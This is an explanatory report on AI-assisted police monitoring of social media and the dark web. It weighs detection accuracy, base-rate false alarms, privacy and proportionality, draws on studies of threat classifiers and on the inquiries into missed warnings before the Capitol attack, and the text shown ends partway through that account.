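# AI-assisted police monitoring of social media and the dark web: effectiveness, privacy and proportionality

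## How police monitoring of open and hidden online sources works

Police forces, intelligence services and immigration agencies use software to collect what people publish on social media, in forums and on hidden websites, and to search it for signs of crime or violence. This raises the questions of whether the practice finds real threats and how much it harms the people whose posts are collected, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

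Much of the appeal of AI-assisted monitoring is that it can process large volumes of material. *AI and policing* (2024), a guide for police forces by Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes investigators with too much material and too little time, and presents automated tools as a way to move from reacting to crimes towards preventing them.

### Open sources, cyber patrols and the dark web

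Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information from sources that anyone can lawfully reach or buy, which an analyst examines for an investigation or a warning. A public post becomes intelligence only when someone gives it a specific use and ties it to an action, as Zara (2023) explains in *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) and Human Rights in Latin America*. The American definition covers "publicly or commercially available information", according to *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* from ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

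In cyber patrolling, police search public online spaces for possible crimes without a particular suspect in mind. The term is common in Latin America. A 2015 resolution of Colombia's National Police authorises the force's cyber centre to patrol the web around the clock for threats to citizens' cybersecurity. Mexico's model for cyber police units describes searching public sources for conduct that is probably criminal. Zara argues that much of this is intelligence work under a milder name, since officers usually do it in secret, for a set purpose and in the hope of early detection.

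The deep web is everything that ordinary search engines do not index, such as webmail, online banking and pages behind a login. The dark web is the small part of it that people can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor. Not all of it is criminal. In 2016, researchers at King's College London classed about 57% of active Tor sites as illicit.

Tor passes traffic through a chain of volunteer-run computers called relays. On the ordinary web, a browser connects to a server's numerical address, which can reveal where the server is. A hidden site on Tor never reveals this address. Its server picks a few relays as introduction points, contacts them through other relays to hide its location from them, and publishes a signed list of them in a directory spread across the Tor network. A visitor's browser fetches the list, checks the signature against the site's long ".onion" address, and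 chooses another relay as a rendezvous point. The browser sends the server the rendezvous point's address and a one-time secret through an introduction point. The server then builds its own chain to the rendezvous point, which matches the secret and relays encrypted messages in both directions. According to the Tor Project, which develops the software, the connection generally runs through six relays, three chosen by each side. This hides the locations of the site and the visitor, but police software can still read an open forum on Tor as any other visitor can.

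### One post, from collection to police action

Suppose a town council is about to vote on closing the public swimming pool. A man who swims there every morning writes on a local forum, under the name "lanefour", "If they shut the pool on Friday I'll burn the town hall down." He is angry but has no plan to burn anything.

Much of the evidence on what AI adds to the handling of such a post comes from *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies. But the applied studies deal mostly with hacking threats and seldom with violence. Most of the papers also date from 2023 to 2025, so they tested weaker models than an agency can buy today.

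The police can get a copy of the post in several ways. A crawler, a program that automatically visits pages and stores copies, may fetch it from the forum. The platform may supply a feed of new posts, or a data broker, a company that gathers and resells personal information, may sell the post along with other records about its author. A language model working as an agent can direct the search by writing its own queries, choosing tools and using what it has just found to decide where to look next. One such system, from Tsinghua University, also crawls Tor sites, although Palmieri and colleagues found only two studies that dealt with the dark web in any depth.

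The copy can be misleading from the start. The swimmer may delete the post an hour later, or add "joking, obviously" in a reply that the crawler never fetches. Other posts are already false when they are posted. The review cites an analysis of 1.96 million tweets from OSINT communities covering the war in Ukraine, which put the share of misinformation at 9% before any AI had processed the material.

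The next step is filtering. A keyword list containing "burn" flags the swimmer, but also people who write about burning their dinner. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as "threat" and "not a threat", does better because engineers train it on examples that people have already labelled. It can also make errors that are hard to spot. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, points out that the suspects in the training examples may share a feature unrelated to why they are suspects, and the filter will then select for that feature.

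A language model needs no such training set. An officer can tell it in plain language to flag statements of intent and ignore jokes, and it can take the surrounding conversation into account. Palmieri and colleagues report a test in which chatbots had to pick out tweets relevant to cybersecurity. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 0.94 and a free alternative scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed items and false alarms. Recognising a topic is easier than telling whether an angry person means what they write. Small changes in the wording of an instruction can also change a model's answer, and none of the reviewed studies measured how often this happens in OSINT work. The filter can flag a harmless post and miss someone planning a fire who writes only "see you all Friday".

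The police now have a nickname and want to identify the person behind it. Account linking means concluding that two accounts belong to the same person, or that an account belongs to a named person. Software pulls names, phone numbers and places out of text, compares them across sites and draws a map of who talks to whom. Argentina's security ministry, for example, bought a licence for Maltego, a program that, according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), cross-checks and displays data from social media, the dark web and personal records. If the police link the nickname to a second "lanefour" account on a running app, and that account belongs to a stranger in another town, every later step concerns the wrong man. Even a correct link puts the swimmer's friends on the map, although they wrote nothing about fires.

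Even lists that officials maintain carefully can record one person as several. In 2006, an American database of terrorism suspects held 325,000 names. According to Müller, officials explained that these represented only about 200,000 people, because many were listed under several names or spellings.

The software then gives the post or its author a score, usually an estimate of probability, and anything above a threshold becomes an alert for a human to examine. Officers can use the ranking to start with the most likely cases. When the danger is rare and grave, designers set the threshold low to miss few cases, and they accept that innocent people will also be flagged. DarkLens, a proposed dark-web tool, would go beyond ranking by automatically matching content to a particular country's criminal law. Palmieri and colleagues object that this would amount to a legal classification without human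 review.

An analyst opens the alert. Machine translation and automatic summaries let one person review many more alerts in a day, but a summary may mention the fire and omit the swimming pool. Reviewers also do not reliably catch software errors. In one experiment, ten professional threat hunters judged reports about hacking, some of them invented by GPT-2, a 2019 model, and accepted the fakes about as often as the genuine ones. The sample was small, though the model was also primitive by present standards. Palmieri and colleagues found no study of an AI agent for OSINT that had tested whether human oversight of the agent works.

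If the analyst takes the alert seriously, a language model may draft the report that follows. The model's output sometimes includes invented facts worded with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. More than twenty of the reviewed studies raise this concern, but only one measured hallucination end to end in an OSINT system, and it found a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. In another test, based on security analysts' routine work, no model produced acceptable reports on complex questions about who was behind an attack. Errors matter more at this stage than at earlier ones because the officers who act on the report may never see the original post.

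The police may do nothing, make a phone call, send extra patrols to the town hall on Friday, or make an arrest. Müller quotes Kim Taipale, a writer broadly in favour of data mining, who held that its results should never trigger police measures automatically. Two officers might visit the swimmer, find an embarrassed man and no petrol, and leave. Friday would then pass without a fire, as it would have done without the visit, but the police file would contain a threat, a visit and no attack, and someone could easily count the case as a success.

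### Three uses of the same tools

Police noticed the swimmer through a search that covered everyone. If officers had started from his name or from the council vote, they would have been using the same software for a different task, with different risks.

Researching a named suspect online continues ordinary detective work, since the police already have a reason to look at this person. The main technical risk is linking the wrong account to the suspect. Under the British Home Office's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice*, a simple search to see whether a suspect is online is unlikely to need formal authorisation, but officers should consider obtaining it once they decide to monitor the profile or copy material from it into a record.

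Monitoring an event or a place, such as a football match, a march or a town hall on a particular day, is limited in time and subject. Officers may want to know how large the crowd will be or whether two groups are heading for the same square, and they can often learn this without identifying anybody. But if they collect the names of people who post about a march, they create a list of people who take part in politics.

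Police can search everyone for unknown threats without starting from a suspect or an event. In what Müller calls pattern-based analysis, software looks for features that might identify a dangerous person among people about whom the police know nothing. Under the British code of practice, police need no authorisation to monitor the internet generally for signs of criminality, provided this is not part of a specific investigation. They normally need none for automated searches for the slang of illegal trades either. The code's stated reason is that such monitoring pays too little attention to any individual to count as surveillance. Under the code, officers should reconsider whether they need authorisation once they focus on particular people. Müller, by contrast, would subject all blanket analysis to the legal controls on investigating one person's affairs, which would rule out its use on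 whole populations.

Advocates and critics both tend to apply evidence about one use of monitoring to another. Detectives finding a known suspect's boasts on a public profile is very weak evidence that software can pick an unknown attacker out of millions of accounts. Nor is a high rate of false alarms in a search of everyone a reason not to look up a suspect's name.

### What would count as working

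Four measures describe how well a monitoring system separates threats from everything else.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | The share of alerts that turn out to be real threats |
| Recall | The share of real threats that the system flags |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless items or people that the system wrongly flags |
| Base rate | The share of real threats among everything or everyone examined |

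A false alarm such as the swimmer's alert lowers precision and raises the false positive rate, two measures that are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that trigger an alert. Because harmless posts vastly outnumber alerts, a vendor can truthfully advertise a tiny false positive rate for a product whose alerts are mostly wrong. This is the normal result when very few posts are real threats. Müller uses the terrorism database as an example, arguing that if a system produces more than 200,000 suspects, nearly all of them must be innocent.

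Recall is the hardest measure to establish because calculating it requires knowing which threats the system missed, including those that were never carried out.

Agencies more often publish counts. According to figures that Zara reports, Mexico's National Guard identified and deactivated 5,920 websites through "cyber monitoring" in 2020, including 342 connected with the theft of financial and personal data. This count measures the unit's activity but doesn't show how many of the sites were harmless, how many similar sites the unit missed, or how many came back under another address.

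Other common totals have the same defect. The number of posts scanned measures the size of the operation rather than its benefit. Police can increase the number of alerts by lowering the threshold for triggering one. Arrests are also an unreliable measure, because an arrest may end without a charge, may punish an offensive remark rather than prevent an attack, or may follow from a neighbour's phone call that would have come in anyway. To credit monitoring with a result, an evaluator has to compare what the police found with what they would have found without monitoring.

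### How collecting public posts can invade privacy

The swimmer published his remark for anyone to read, but he may still have had some claim to privacy in it. Under the British code of practice, people who post on sites meant for a wide audience are less likely to have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they post. Some expectation can remain, even for a person who never switched on the privacy settings, because people do not generally publish things so that investigators can use them covertly.

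It is also not always clear what counts as "public" online. Zara notes that many platforms show posts only to visitors with an account, that some do not let users limit who sees their posts, and that many users do not know such settings exist. Uruguay's data protection authority does not treat the internet as a public source.

The strongest reason for concern is aggregation, because facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a private life when combined. The British code gives the example of a café. Officials who drive past once to photograph the front learn nothing private about anyone, but they probably learn something private if they return repeatedly to establish who is there and when. Similarly, a year of the swimmer's posts about the water temperature, each trivial by itself, shows when his house is empty, who his friends are and which weeks he was too ill to swim.

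Police monitoring also differs from overhearing a remark in a pub because the police copy remains after the author has deleted the original and perhaps changed their mind. In another of the code's examples, a customer gives a shop assistant a name and telephone number. Other people can overhear, but the customer can reasonably expect that nobody is separately recording the details for another purpose.

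Monitoring can also involve inferring facts that a person never posted. Palmieri and colleagues describe GeoLocator, a language-model tool that worked out precise locations from single photographs, though its makers tried it on only three social media posts. Similar reasoning can produce guesses about someone's religion, health or politics. A wrong guess may do more harm than a correct one, because the person does not know it exists and cannot correct it.

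Monitoring also harms some people whom no officer looks up. Some people avoid lawful speech or association because they think they are watched, which is called a chilling effect. This can happen whether or not anyone reads their posts, because it depends on what they believe about the monitoring.

### The argument about machine readers

Software processes almost everything a monitoring system collects, and people read very little of it. In 2005, during the dispute over the US National Security Agency's screening of communications, the American judge Richard Posner argued that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". His argument has some merit, since a telephone company's computer goes through every customer's calls to print bills, and few customers feel spied upon. Europol similarly says that police can process less personal data by using software that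 extracts names and phone numbers from messages without necessarily going through the content.

Müller replies with a dilemma about whether the machine understands what it analyses. If it does, private information has been understood without permission, which is a breach of privacy. If it does not, its output is only a probability, which is of no use until a person reads the file and decides what it means. He adds that the machine's output is wrong too often to give the investigator legal grounds for opening the file, so the investigator would have to read it to find out whether there was any reason to do so.

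In 2007, Müller could write that almost everyone agreed computers understand nothing. Language models have made that more disputed, but his dilemma applies whether or not computers understand. Its main gap concerns posts that software scans and discards unread. Müller holds that the breach of privacy occurs when a person gets involved, so his argument covers people whom the system flags but not the much larger number whom it doesn't. Storage closes part of that gap, because an agency that keeps copies can open them later for a new purpose, and Müller warns that such uses are hard to prevent once an organisation has access. The dilemma also doesn't settle which information is private. For public posts, that depends on how they are aggregated, how long they remain available and what can be inferred from them.

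### The four questions of proportionality

Privacy is not an absolute right, and human rights law allows the state to intrude on it under conditions. Proportionality is the legal requirement that an intrusion be suited to a legitimate aim, necessary for it and not excessive. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in a judgment that Zara quotes, also requires that a law provide for the intrusion. Courts word the test differently, as the European rulings on police data show, but it comes down to four questions:

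1. Lawful basis: does a law authorise this monitoring and set limits to it?
2. Legitimate aim: is the purpose one that the state may pursue, such as preventing arson, rather than keeping track of the council's critics?
3. Necessity: does the monitoring actually help to achieve that aim, and would something less intrusive do as well, such as a guard at the town hall on Friday?
4. Balance: is the benefit large enough to justify the harm to everyone affected, including the people whom the system flags by mistake?

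Müller distrusts the last of these. In his view, privacy is a right, not a good to be weighed against safety or efficient policing, so only the person's consent or rules that society has agreed on can permit a breach. That makes the first question the most important. The third depends on evidence that agencies seldom publish. Nobody can show that a system is necessary without knowing how many real threats it finds and how many the police would have found without it.

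## Experiments on detecting violent threats in online posts

Researchers usually measure precision and recall by running software on posts that people have already labelled as threatening or harmless. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the labels usually record how a reader judged a post rather than what its author later did. Systems are also hard to compare. A review by Palmieri and colleagues found no standard open benchmark for AI in open-source intelligence, and researchers had tested the agents in that review only when nobody was trying to fool them.

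### Rare threats in ordinary posts

For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 posts each from Reddit, Parler (a platform popular with the American right) and incels.is (a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate). Three trained coders read every post, and the majority decided its label. A post counted as violent if it threatened or used physical force in a way likely to cause harm, including psychological harm. "I am going to kill you" qualified even if the author lived on another continent. Jokes, satire and news reports about killings were not counted as violent.

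By this standard, only 243 of the 30,000 posts, or 0.81%, were violent. The share was 0.12% on Reddit, which bans violent content, 0.73% on the incel forum and 1.56% on Parler. The coders disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times as many as they finally labelled violent. The hard cases included implied or hypothetical threats, violent metaphors and jokes, so the coders would probably also have disagreed about the swimmer's remark about burning down the town hall.

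The researchers then tried a simple classifier that counts words and ignores their order. Because violent posts were scarce, they tested it on a set with equal numbers of violent and harmless posts. Precision and recall were both about 74%, apparently averaged over the two kinds of post. A classifier trained on YouTube comments did worse on these posts, with 72% precision and 68% recall. On YouTube comments, recall was 82% for a classifier trained on YouTube and 72% for one trained on the other three platforms. The classifiers often missed euphemisms, coded language and historical allusions, such as mentions of guillotines.

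A balanced test makes a system look much better than it would be in use. If this classifier misjudged 26% of posts of either kind and were run on all 30,000 posts, it would catch about 179 of the 243 violent ones but also flag about 7,900 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 74% to about 2%.

Language models do far better. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, fine-tuned three small open models, which means that they trained them further on labelled examples. Their 915 threats came from a collection of threatening English texts and from a hate-speech dataset whose makers had sorted its entries by type. They mixed these with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless texts and kept a tenth of each mixture for testing. They published F-scores, which combine precision and recall in a single number, but the scores are enough to work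 out both measures. These are the results for Llama-2, a 2023 model, with harmless texts from the same hate-speech dataset:

| Threats in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 93 of 192 texts (48%) | 95% | 90% |
| 93 of 592 texts (16%) | 89% | 75% |
| 95 of 1,092 texts (9%) | 93% | 86% |

The results do not worsen steadily as threats become rarer, perhaps because each test contained fewer than 100 threats, so a few texts could shift the percentages. In the hardest mixture, the model found 82 of 95 threats and wrongly flagged 6 of 997 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 0.6%. Its F1 score was 90%. BERT, an older kind of language model, scored at most 49% on the same test.

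If Llama-2 kept these error rates on Reddit, where 0.12% of posts were violent, about 15% of its alerts would be correct. The share would probably be lower in practice, because Nguyen and colleagues took their harmless texts from material rated as not hateful. Their tests therefore left out angry, abusive posts that stop short of a threat, which are the posts software is most likely to mistake for threats.

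### Slang, other languages and models that flag too much

Extremists often write in a private vocabulary. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, gathered 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and accepted 1,401 incel words and 399 Stormfront words as group slang. The best language model, Llama 3.3, made the same judgements without any training for the task, with F1 scores of 80% for the incel words and 64% for the Stormfront words. The incel score fell to 71% when words built from stock parts such as "-cel" were excluded.

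Recognising slang is easier than understanding it. On the incel forum, "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, a reference to the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama 3.3 translated it as experiencing extreme distress or rage, and an analyst who saw only the translation might have closed the alert.

Example posts and further training can correct much of this weakness. When de Kock and colleagues gave the model ten posts that used a word, it defined 90% of the incel terms correctly, compared with 45% when it had only the word and a definition of group slang. With example posts, it defined 74% of Stormfront's terms correctly, probably because many are acronyms or symbols whose meaning the surrounding sentence does not reveal. In the recognition task, example posts raised most models' recall but lowered their precision, because the models also accepted more ordinary words as slang. Further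 training on the forums' posts improved a smaller model's score by up to five percentage points when it graded how radical English texts were. The gains in French were smaller, since most of the posts were in English.

Some models miss much of the harmful content, while others flag more harmless content by mistake. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested models on comments, about half of which were toxic. GPT-4.1 missed 42% of the toxic comments, but 94% of the comments it flagged were toxic. GPT-3.5 with added context found 79% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found more extreme over-flagging when models were given one sentence at a time. The models often found more than 85% of the harmful sentences, but often fewer than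 30% of the sentences they flagged were harmful. They often labelled 60–70% of sentences harmful when the true share was 10–40%.

Toxic language is not the same as a threat, so these results are only a rough guide. A test closer to an analyst's job had similar results, although it concerns hacking. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), models had to choose which articles deserved an analyst's attention. Recall was often above 90%, but precision was typically below 40%. Knowing a subject does not guarantee good filtering. Palmieri and colleagues report that GPT-4o, one of the models tested in *CyberThreat-Eval*, scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72%.

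Classifiers can also score highly because the test material is unusually clear. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025) report that their classifier correctly detected attitudes linked to terrorism 97% of the time and to extremism 81% of the time. They tested it on 839 quotations by terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians from the website Wikiquote. These quotations are usually clearer and more striking than forum posts, because people collect them for those qualities.

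*Beyond the pale* (2026) used recent language models to look for extremist text in an enormous collection of documents for training AI, but could not measure what share of the extremist documents the models found (recall). Rechecking everything the models had discarded was not possible, and a small random sample would probably have contained too few extremist documents for a reliable estimate. The paper therefore treats its count as a minimum.

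### When the labels are guesses

Someone labelling threats can see the words they are judging, but adverts for sexual services seldom mention the force, fraud or coercion involved in sex trafficking. A person working independently and a person under a trafficker's control may post the same text.

Experts can disagree widely about which adverts are linked to trafficking. In *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking* (2016), a police specialist and a trafficking survivor examined the same 150 adverts. The officer linked 38 to trafficking and the survivor 139, but both linked only 31. The researchers treated an advert as negative if either expert had rejected it, which gave them 119 negative examples. Both experts had rejected only four of these.

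*Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* (2017) describes a larger dataset, Trafficking-10k, which also relies on opinion. Three specialists rated how suspicious each advert seemed, on a seven-step scale from "Certainly no" to "Certainly yes". A classifier trained on these ratings learns to predict the specialists' suspicions, so high precision would show that it imitates them well but not how often they are right.

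Police cases offer firmer evidence, but they can introduce a different error. *Always Lurking* (2017) explains that researchers used phone numbers from known or suspected cases to find positive examples, then picked groups of adverts at random as negatives. Some of the random adverts may have involved undiscovered trafficking. Collecting the two groups differently also biased the training data, because a classifier can score well by detecting differences in how the researchers collected each group.

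*The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026) labels a job advert risky if its phone number also appears on an escort site, and safe otherwise. The paper acknowledges that this does not directly observe trafficking. The rule would label a trafficker's advert safe if it used a new number, and could label an honest employer's advert risky if a sex worker had previously used the same number.

Some researchers look for connections between adverts instead of predicting trafficking. Saxena (2026), in *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, uses writing style to link adverts that may have the same author, and *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) presents models that group similar adverts. Investigators can check whether two adverts share an author more easily than they can identify coercion from the text, but they still have to establish coercion by other means.

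### Two early field tests

EMBERS was a system for forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, supported its development. According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), the system had issued forecasts around the clock since November 2012, using tweets, news, blogs and economic data. Several models used different sources, and another component merged their forecasts and suppressed some. MITRE, an organisation outside the development team, scored the results.

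EMBERS forecast the rise and fall in protests in Brazil in June 2013. It also outperformed forecasts based only on how often unrest normally occurs. This comparison matters because the region had hundreds of such events every month, so a forecaster who always predicted another strike in a large city would often have been right. The team's *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) reported missed events as well as successes, and separately assessed how well the system forecast rare or significant events.

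The success of EMBERS is little evidence that similar systems could find an unknown attacker. The system forecast crowd events, which were common, and did not have to identify anyone. Many protests are also lawful, so correctly forecasting one does not necessarily mean detecting a threat.

In *Can we predict a riot?* (2017), Alsaedi, Burnap and Rana of Cardiff University applied their software to tweets from the 2011 riots in England to examine whether Twitter could reveal disorder sooner than reports to the police. Cardiff University's *Detecting riots with Twitter* (2017) says that the software detected serious incidents, such as break-ins at shops and burning cars, before anyone had reported them to London's Metropolitan Police. The technology site Gizmodo gives the example of a 9:54 pm tweet about looting on Fore Street, posted about 45 minutes before the looting first appeared in police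 records.

Burnap told Gizmodo that the "prediction" meant detecting an event before it was reported. The looting had already begun, and a witness had written about it. A 45-minute lead could still help a commander decide where to send officers. But the researchers worked with stored tweets years later, so they did not show that a control room could have picked out the right message from that night's rumours and trusted it. Police faced the same difficulty when riots broke out again in 2024.

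### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose that police monitor 10 million users of a platform, 100 of whom are planning violence. Their system has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so it flags 90 of the planners and 99,999 of the other 9,999,900 users. Its precision is 90 divided by 100,089, or about 0.09%.

| Search | Real cases flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, 100 planners, 1% false positive rate | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
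| The same users, 0.01% false positive rate | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Forum of 1,000 members, 50 offenders, 1% false positive rate | 45 | 9 or 10 | 83% |

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Half the alerts in the mass search would be correct only if the system wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless person in 111,000. One officer would need more than 50 years to do a first check of everyone on the original list, assuming an hour per person.

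The example may even understate the problem of false alarms. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism, counted 74 extremist attacks and disrupted plots nationwide in 2025. The example also applies the false positive rate to people, while most classifiers judge posts. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts and its errors were independent, someone who wrote 100 harmless posts would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one alert.

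The calculation shows that an alert from a mass search is not, by itself, a reason to treat someone as dangerous. The search may still be useful, because a flagged person is about 90 times as likely to be a planner as a randomly chosen user. A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave 81 planners and about 1,000 others, so about 7.5% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But a test based on the same posts will tend to repeat the first test's mistakes.

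Independent evidence that a user intends violence usually has to come from outside the platform. Pelzer (2020) argues in *Early Warning?* that establishing intent inevitably means investigating the person offline, and that monitoring whole platforms would create hundreds of such investigations every day. Pelzer would rather use software to help police assess and monitor extremists they already know. In group discussions for a related research project, ordinary citizens largely accepted monitoring of known extremists but largely rejected mass surveillance.

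The forum in the table shows why the argument against mass searching is not also an argument against targeted searching. The software is no more accurate there, but the police have chosen a place where 5% of members are offenders. The false positive rate might well be higher than 1%, since harmless members of a violent forum share its slang and anger. At 10%, precision would fall to 32%, which is still hundreds of times higher than in the mass search.

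A targeted search still depends on good reasons for choosing the target, and it can't avoid flagging innocent people. The evidence for tools that assess individuals is also limited. Pelzer describes the Profile Risk Assessment Tool, which compares a person's writing with that of past attackers who acted alone. The tool could distinguish such attackers from randomly selected users, but the data included only 11 politically or religiously motivated offenders.

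### How often attackers reveal their plans

The 90% recall in the calculation assumes that nearly every planner writes something software could detect, but many do not. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) examined 180 people who, between 2016 and 2020, carried out attacks that killed or injured at least three others. Two-thirds (119) had made threatening or otherwise concerning statements beforehand, counting statements made in any form to anyone. Only 42 of the 180 (23%) were known to have made such statements online.

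This limits what online monitoring could have found, however good the software. The true figure may be higher, because the investigators may have missed deleted posts. But some of the 42 wrote in places that police could not freely read, and some of their posts were about suicide or earlier shootings rather than a coming attack. If the 100 planners in the calculation behaved like these attackers, about 23 would write something relevant online and the system would flag about 21 of them, along with the same 99,999 other people.

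Other research finds that many attackers give no warning. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 American attackers from 1966 to 2019 in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* and found that nearly half had leaked their plans. Leaking was more common among those who had received counselling or were suicidal, so the researchers suggest that it may often be a cry for help. Pelzer describes a project in Germany that examined the case files of 72 convicted jihadists. Only a few of the files contained anything the offenders had written on online platforms or in chatrooms.

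When warnings exist, they are often vague or late. Of the 180 attackers in the Secret Service study, 41 had threatened the person or group they later attacked. Only 16 said where they would strike and 14 said when. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 had posted hateful messages on the social network Gab. But according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, only one revealed his intention, and it appeared about one minute before the attack. The Secret Service puts the interval at five minutes, but either interval would have left police little time to act.

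A system could identify more attackers by flagging broader signs, such as anger or an interest in past shootings, but it would also flag many more harmless people. The U.S. Secret Service stresses that most people who show such behaviour never commit an attack.

In 82% of the foiled school attacks that the agency has studied, someone who learned of concerning statements reported them, which led to the plot's discovery and prevention. Such a person often knows who made the statements and can judge them in context, which a classifier cannot easily do. The figure doesn't show how many plots police monitoring would have found if nobody had come forward. Attackers also disclose their plans less often than foiled plots suggest. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found such disclosure more often in averted shootings than in completed ones.

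Attacks can happen even after someone has given a warning. In the Secret Service study, 125 of the 180 attackers had behaved in ways that worried other people, and in 76 of these cases someone told the police, an employer, a school or another body able to respond. One of the attackers killed 23 people at a superstore in 2019. Weeks earlier, according to the family's lawyers, his mother had called the local police because she was worried that he had bought a rifle. She said that he had made no threats, the officer told her that he owned the gun legally, and the police took no further action.

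## Missed warnings before the Capitol attack and the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom

Official inquiries into two outbreaks of violence offer some evidence of what agencies do with correct alerts, which accuracy tests don't show. The inquiries examined what the authorities had known beforehand. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. In the summer of 2024, riots spread through towns in England and Northern Ireland after a knife attack on children in Southport and false rumours about the attacker.

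The Capitol attack should have been easier to foresee than the 2024 UK riots. Its date and place were known weeks ahead, and many of the people involved discussed their intentions in public.

### What the collectors saw

The Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, must by law supply intelligence to state and local authorities. Its open-source collectors search social media and other public sources around the clock. The fullest account of their work before the Capitol attack is *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022), by the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog.

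The office's rules let a collector report a post on any one of three grounds:

- It contained a true threat or incitement to violence, and not hyperbole.
- It improved the office's understanding of a known threat actor, such as a group that earlier intelligence had covered.
- It showed a risk of violence during a "heightened threat environment".

A second collector reviewed each draft before it went to a senior collector and a supervisor. From October 30, 2020, reports about the election also needed clearance from the department's lawyers and an intelligence oversight officer. The office then published approved reports on a network open to police and other officials across the country.

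On December 29, the office's counterterrorism analysts sent the collectors an urgent request for threats connected with January 6. They explained that the information would be worthless by January 7, and that people might delete their posts as the day approached. Seven collectors searched, and five of them entered threats in a shared document. These are some of the posts that reached the collectors, including one that colleagues in the field had sent earlier:

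| Date | What the post contained | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| December 21 | A man's plan to kill at least 50 protesters | A collector could not find the original and asked the field staff about it, but they never replied |
| December 30 | A claim that there would be too few police to stop the armed people arriving | A collector recorded it, but nobody drafted a report |
| January 2 | A map of the Capitol's entrances and exits | Two collectors discussed it in private messages |
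| January 3 | Talk of storming Congress, bringing guns and hanging politicians | Two collectors decided that it did not meet the reporting threshold |
| January 4 | Apparent threats to police officers | One shift thought it reportable, but later shifts called it hyperbole |
| January 4 | Plans to die in the coming violence | A collector drafted a report, then dropped it |
| January 5 | A search for somewhere armed people could park near Washington | A collector submitted a report, which the office published on January 8 |

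On January 2, one collector wrote, "I feel like people are actually going to try and hurt politicians." Some collectors told each other that they would stay at home on January 6. But the office published nothing about these threats until two days after the attack.

The public version of the inspector general's report blacks out much of the posts' wording, so outsiders cannot judge how specific most of the posts were.

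### Detection, judgment and communication

Detection of threats before the Capitol attack mostly worked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten agencies with a role in preparing for January 6. Before the attack, seven of them had obtained public posts about possible violence that day, according to GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2022). There were gaps, such as the threat to kill 50 protesters that the collector could not trace, but the office did have alarming material.

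The collectors' judgment was a bigger problem. They told the inspector general that they had not thought storming the Capitol was possible, so they treated talk of it as hyperbole. Two said that such threats were common online. Once they had ruled out the first ground for reporting, they generally ignored the other two. One collector found posts about January 6 by the Proud Boys, a far-right group that counted as a known threat actor. A colleague advised against reporting the posts but did not consider whether they added to what the office knew about the group.

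The third ground might also have applied, because the office had issued more than 15 warnings about a heightened threat from domestic extremists. A senior official, however, told the inspector general that the collectors were not working in a heightened threat environment at the time. One collector wrote on January 3 that there were threats but "our threshold is just very high now".

The collectors told auditors that they had written no reports because the threats were not credible. But the reporting procedure, as quoted in GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023), includes no credibility test, and a senior official in the collection team explained that other divisions were supposed to assess credibility once a report was written. Because the collectors wrote no reports, those divisions could not do so.

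The collectors' inexperience made this worse. Many collectors had left after the team moved to round-the-clock shifts in 2019, and 16 of the 21 working on January 6 had been there less than a year. New staff learned mainly by sitting beside colleagues, which the pandemic made harder. In September 2020, two members of the team put together a formal course within a few weeks, without help from the department's training academy, which would normally have taken about six months to develop one.

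More experienced agencies made a similar mistake. Most expected a repeat of the street fights between protesters and counterprotesters that had followed two earlier marches in Washington. Six of the ten agencies warned of such clashes in writing, but only the FBI and the Capitol Police, the force that guards Congress, named Congress or the Capitol as a possible target. Just Security's *FBI, DHS Failed to Take Jan. 6 Threats Seriously, Senate Report Says* reports that a later Senate inquiry also blamed the belief that nobody could storm the building. The inquiry recommended that agencies check whether they tend to dismiss intelligence about unprecedented events.

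Communication failed even when someone judged a threat to be serious. The one report that a collector submitted before the attack shows how:

1. At 8:59 am on January 5, the collector sent the draft for review.
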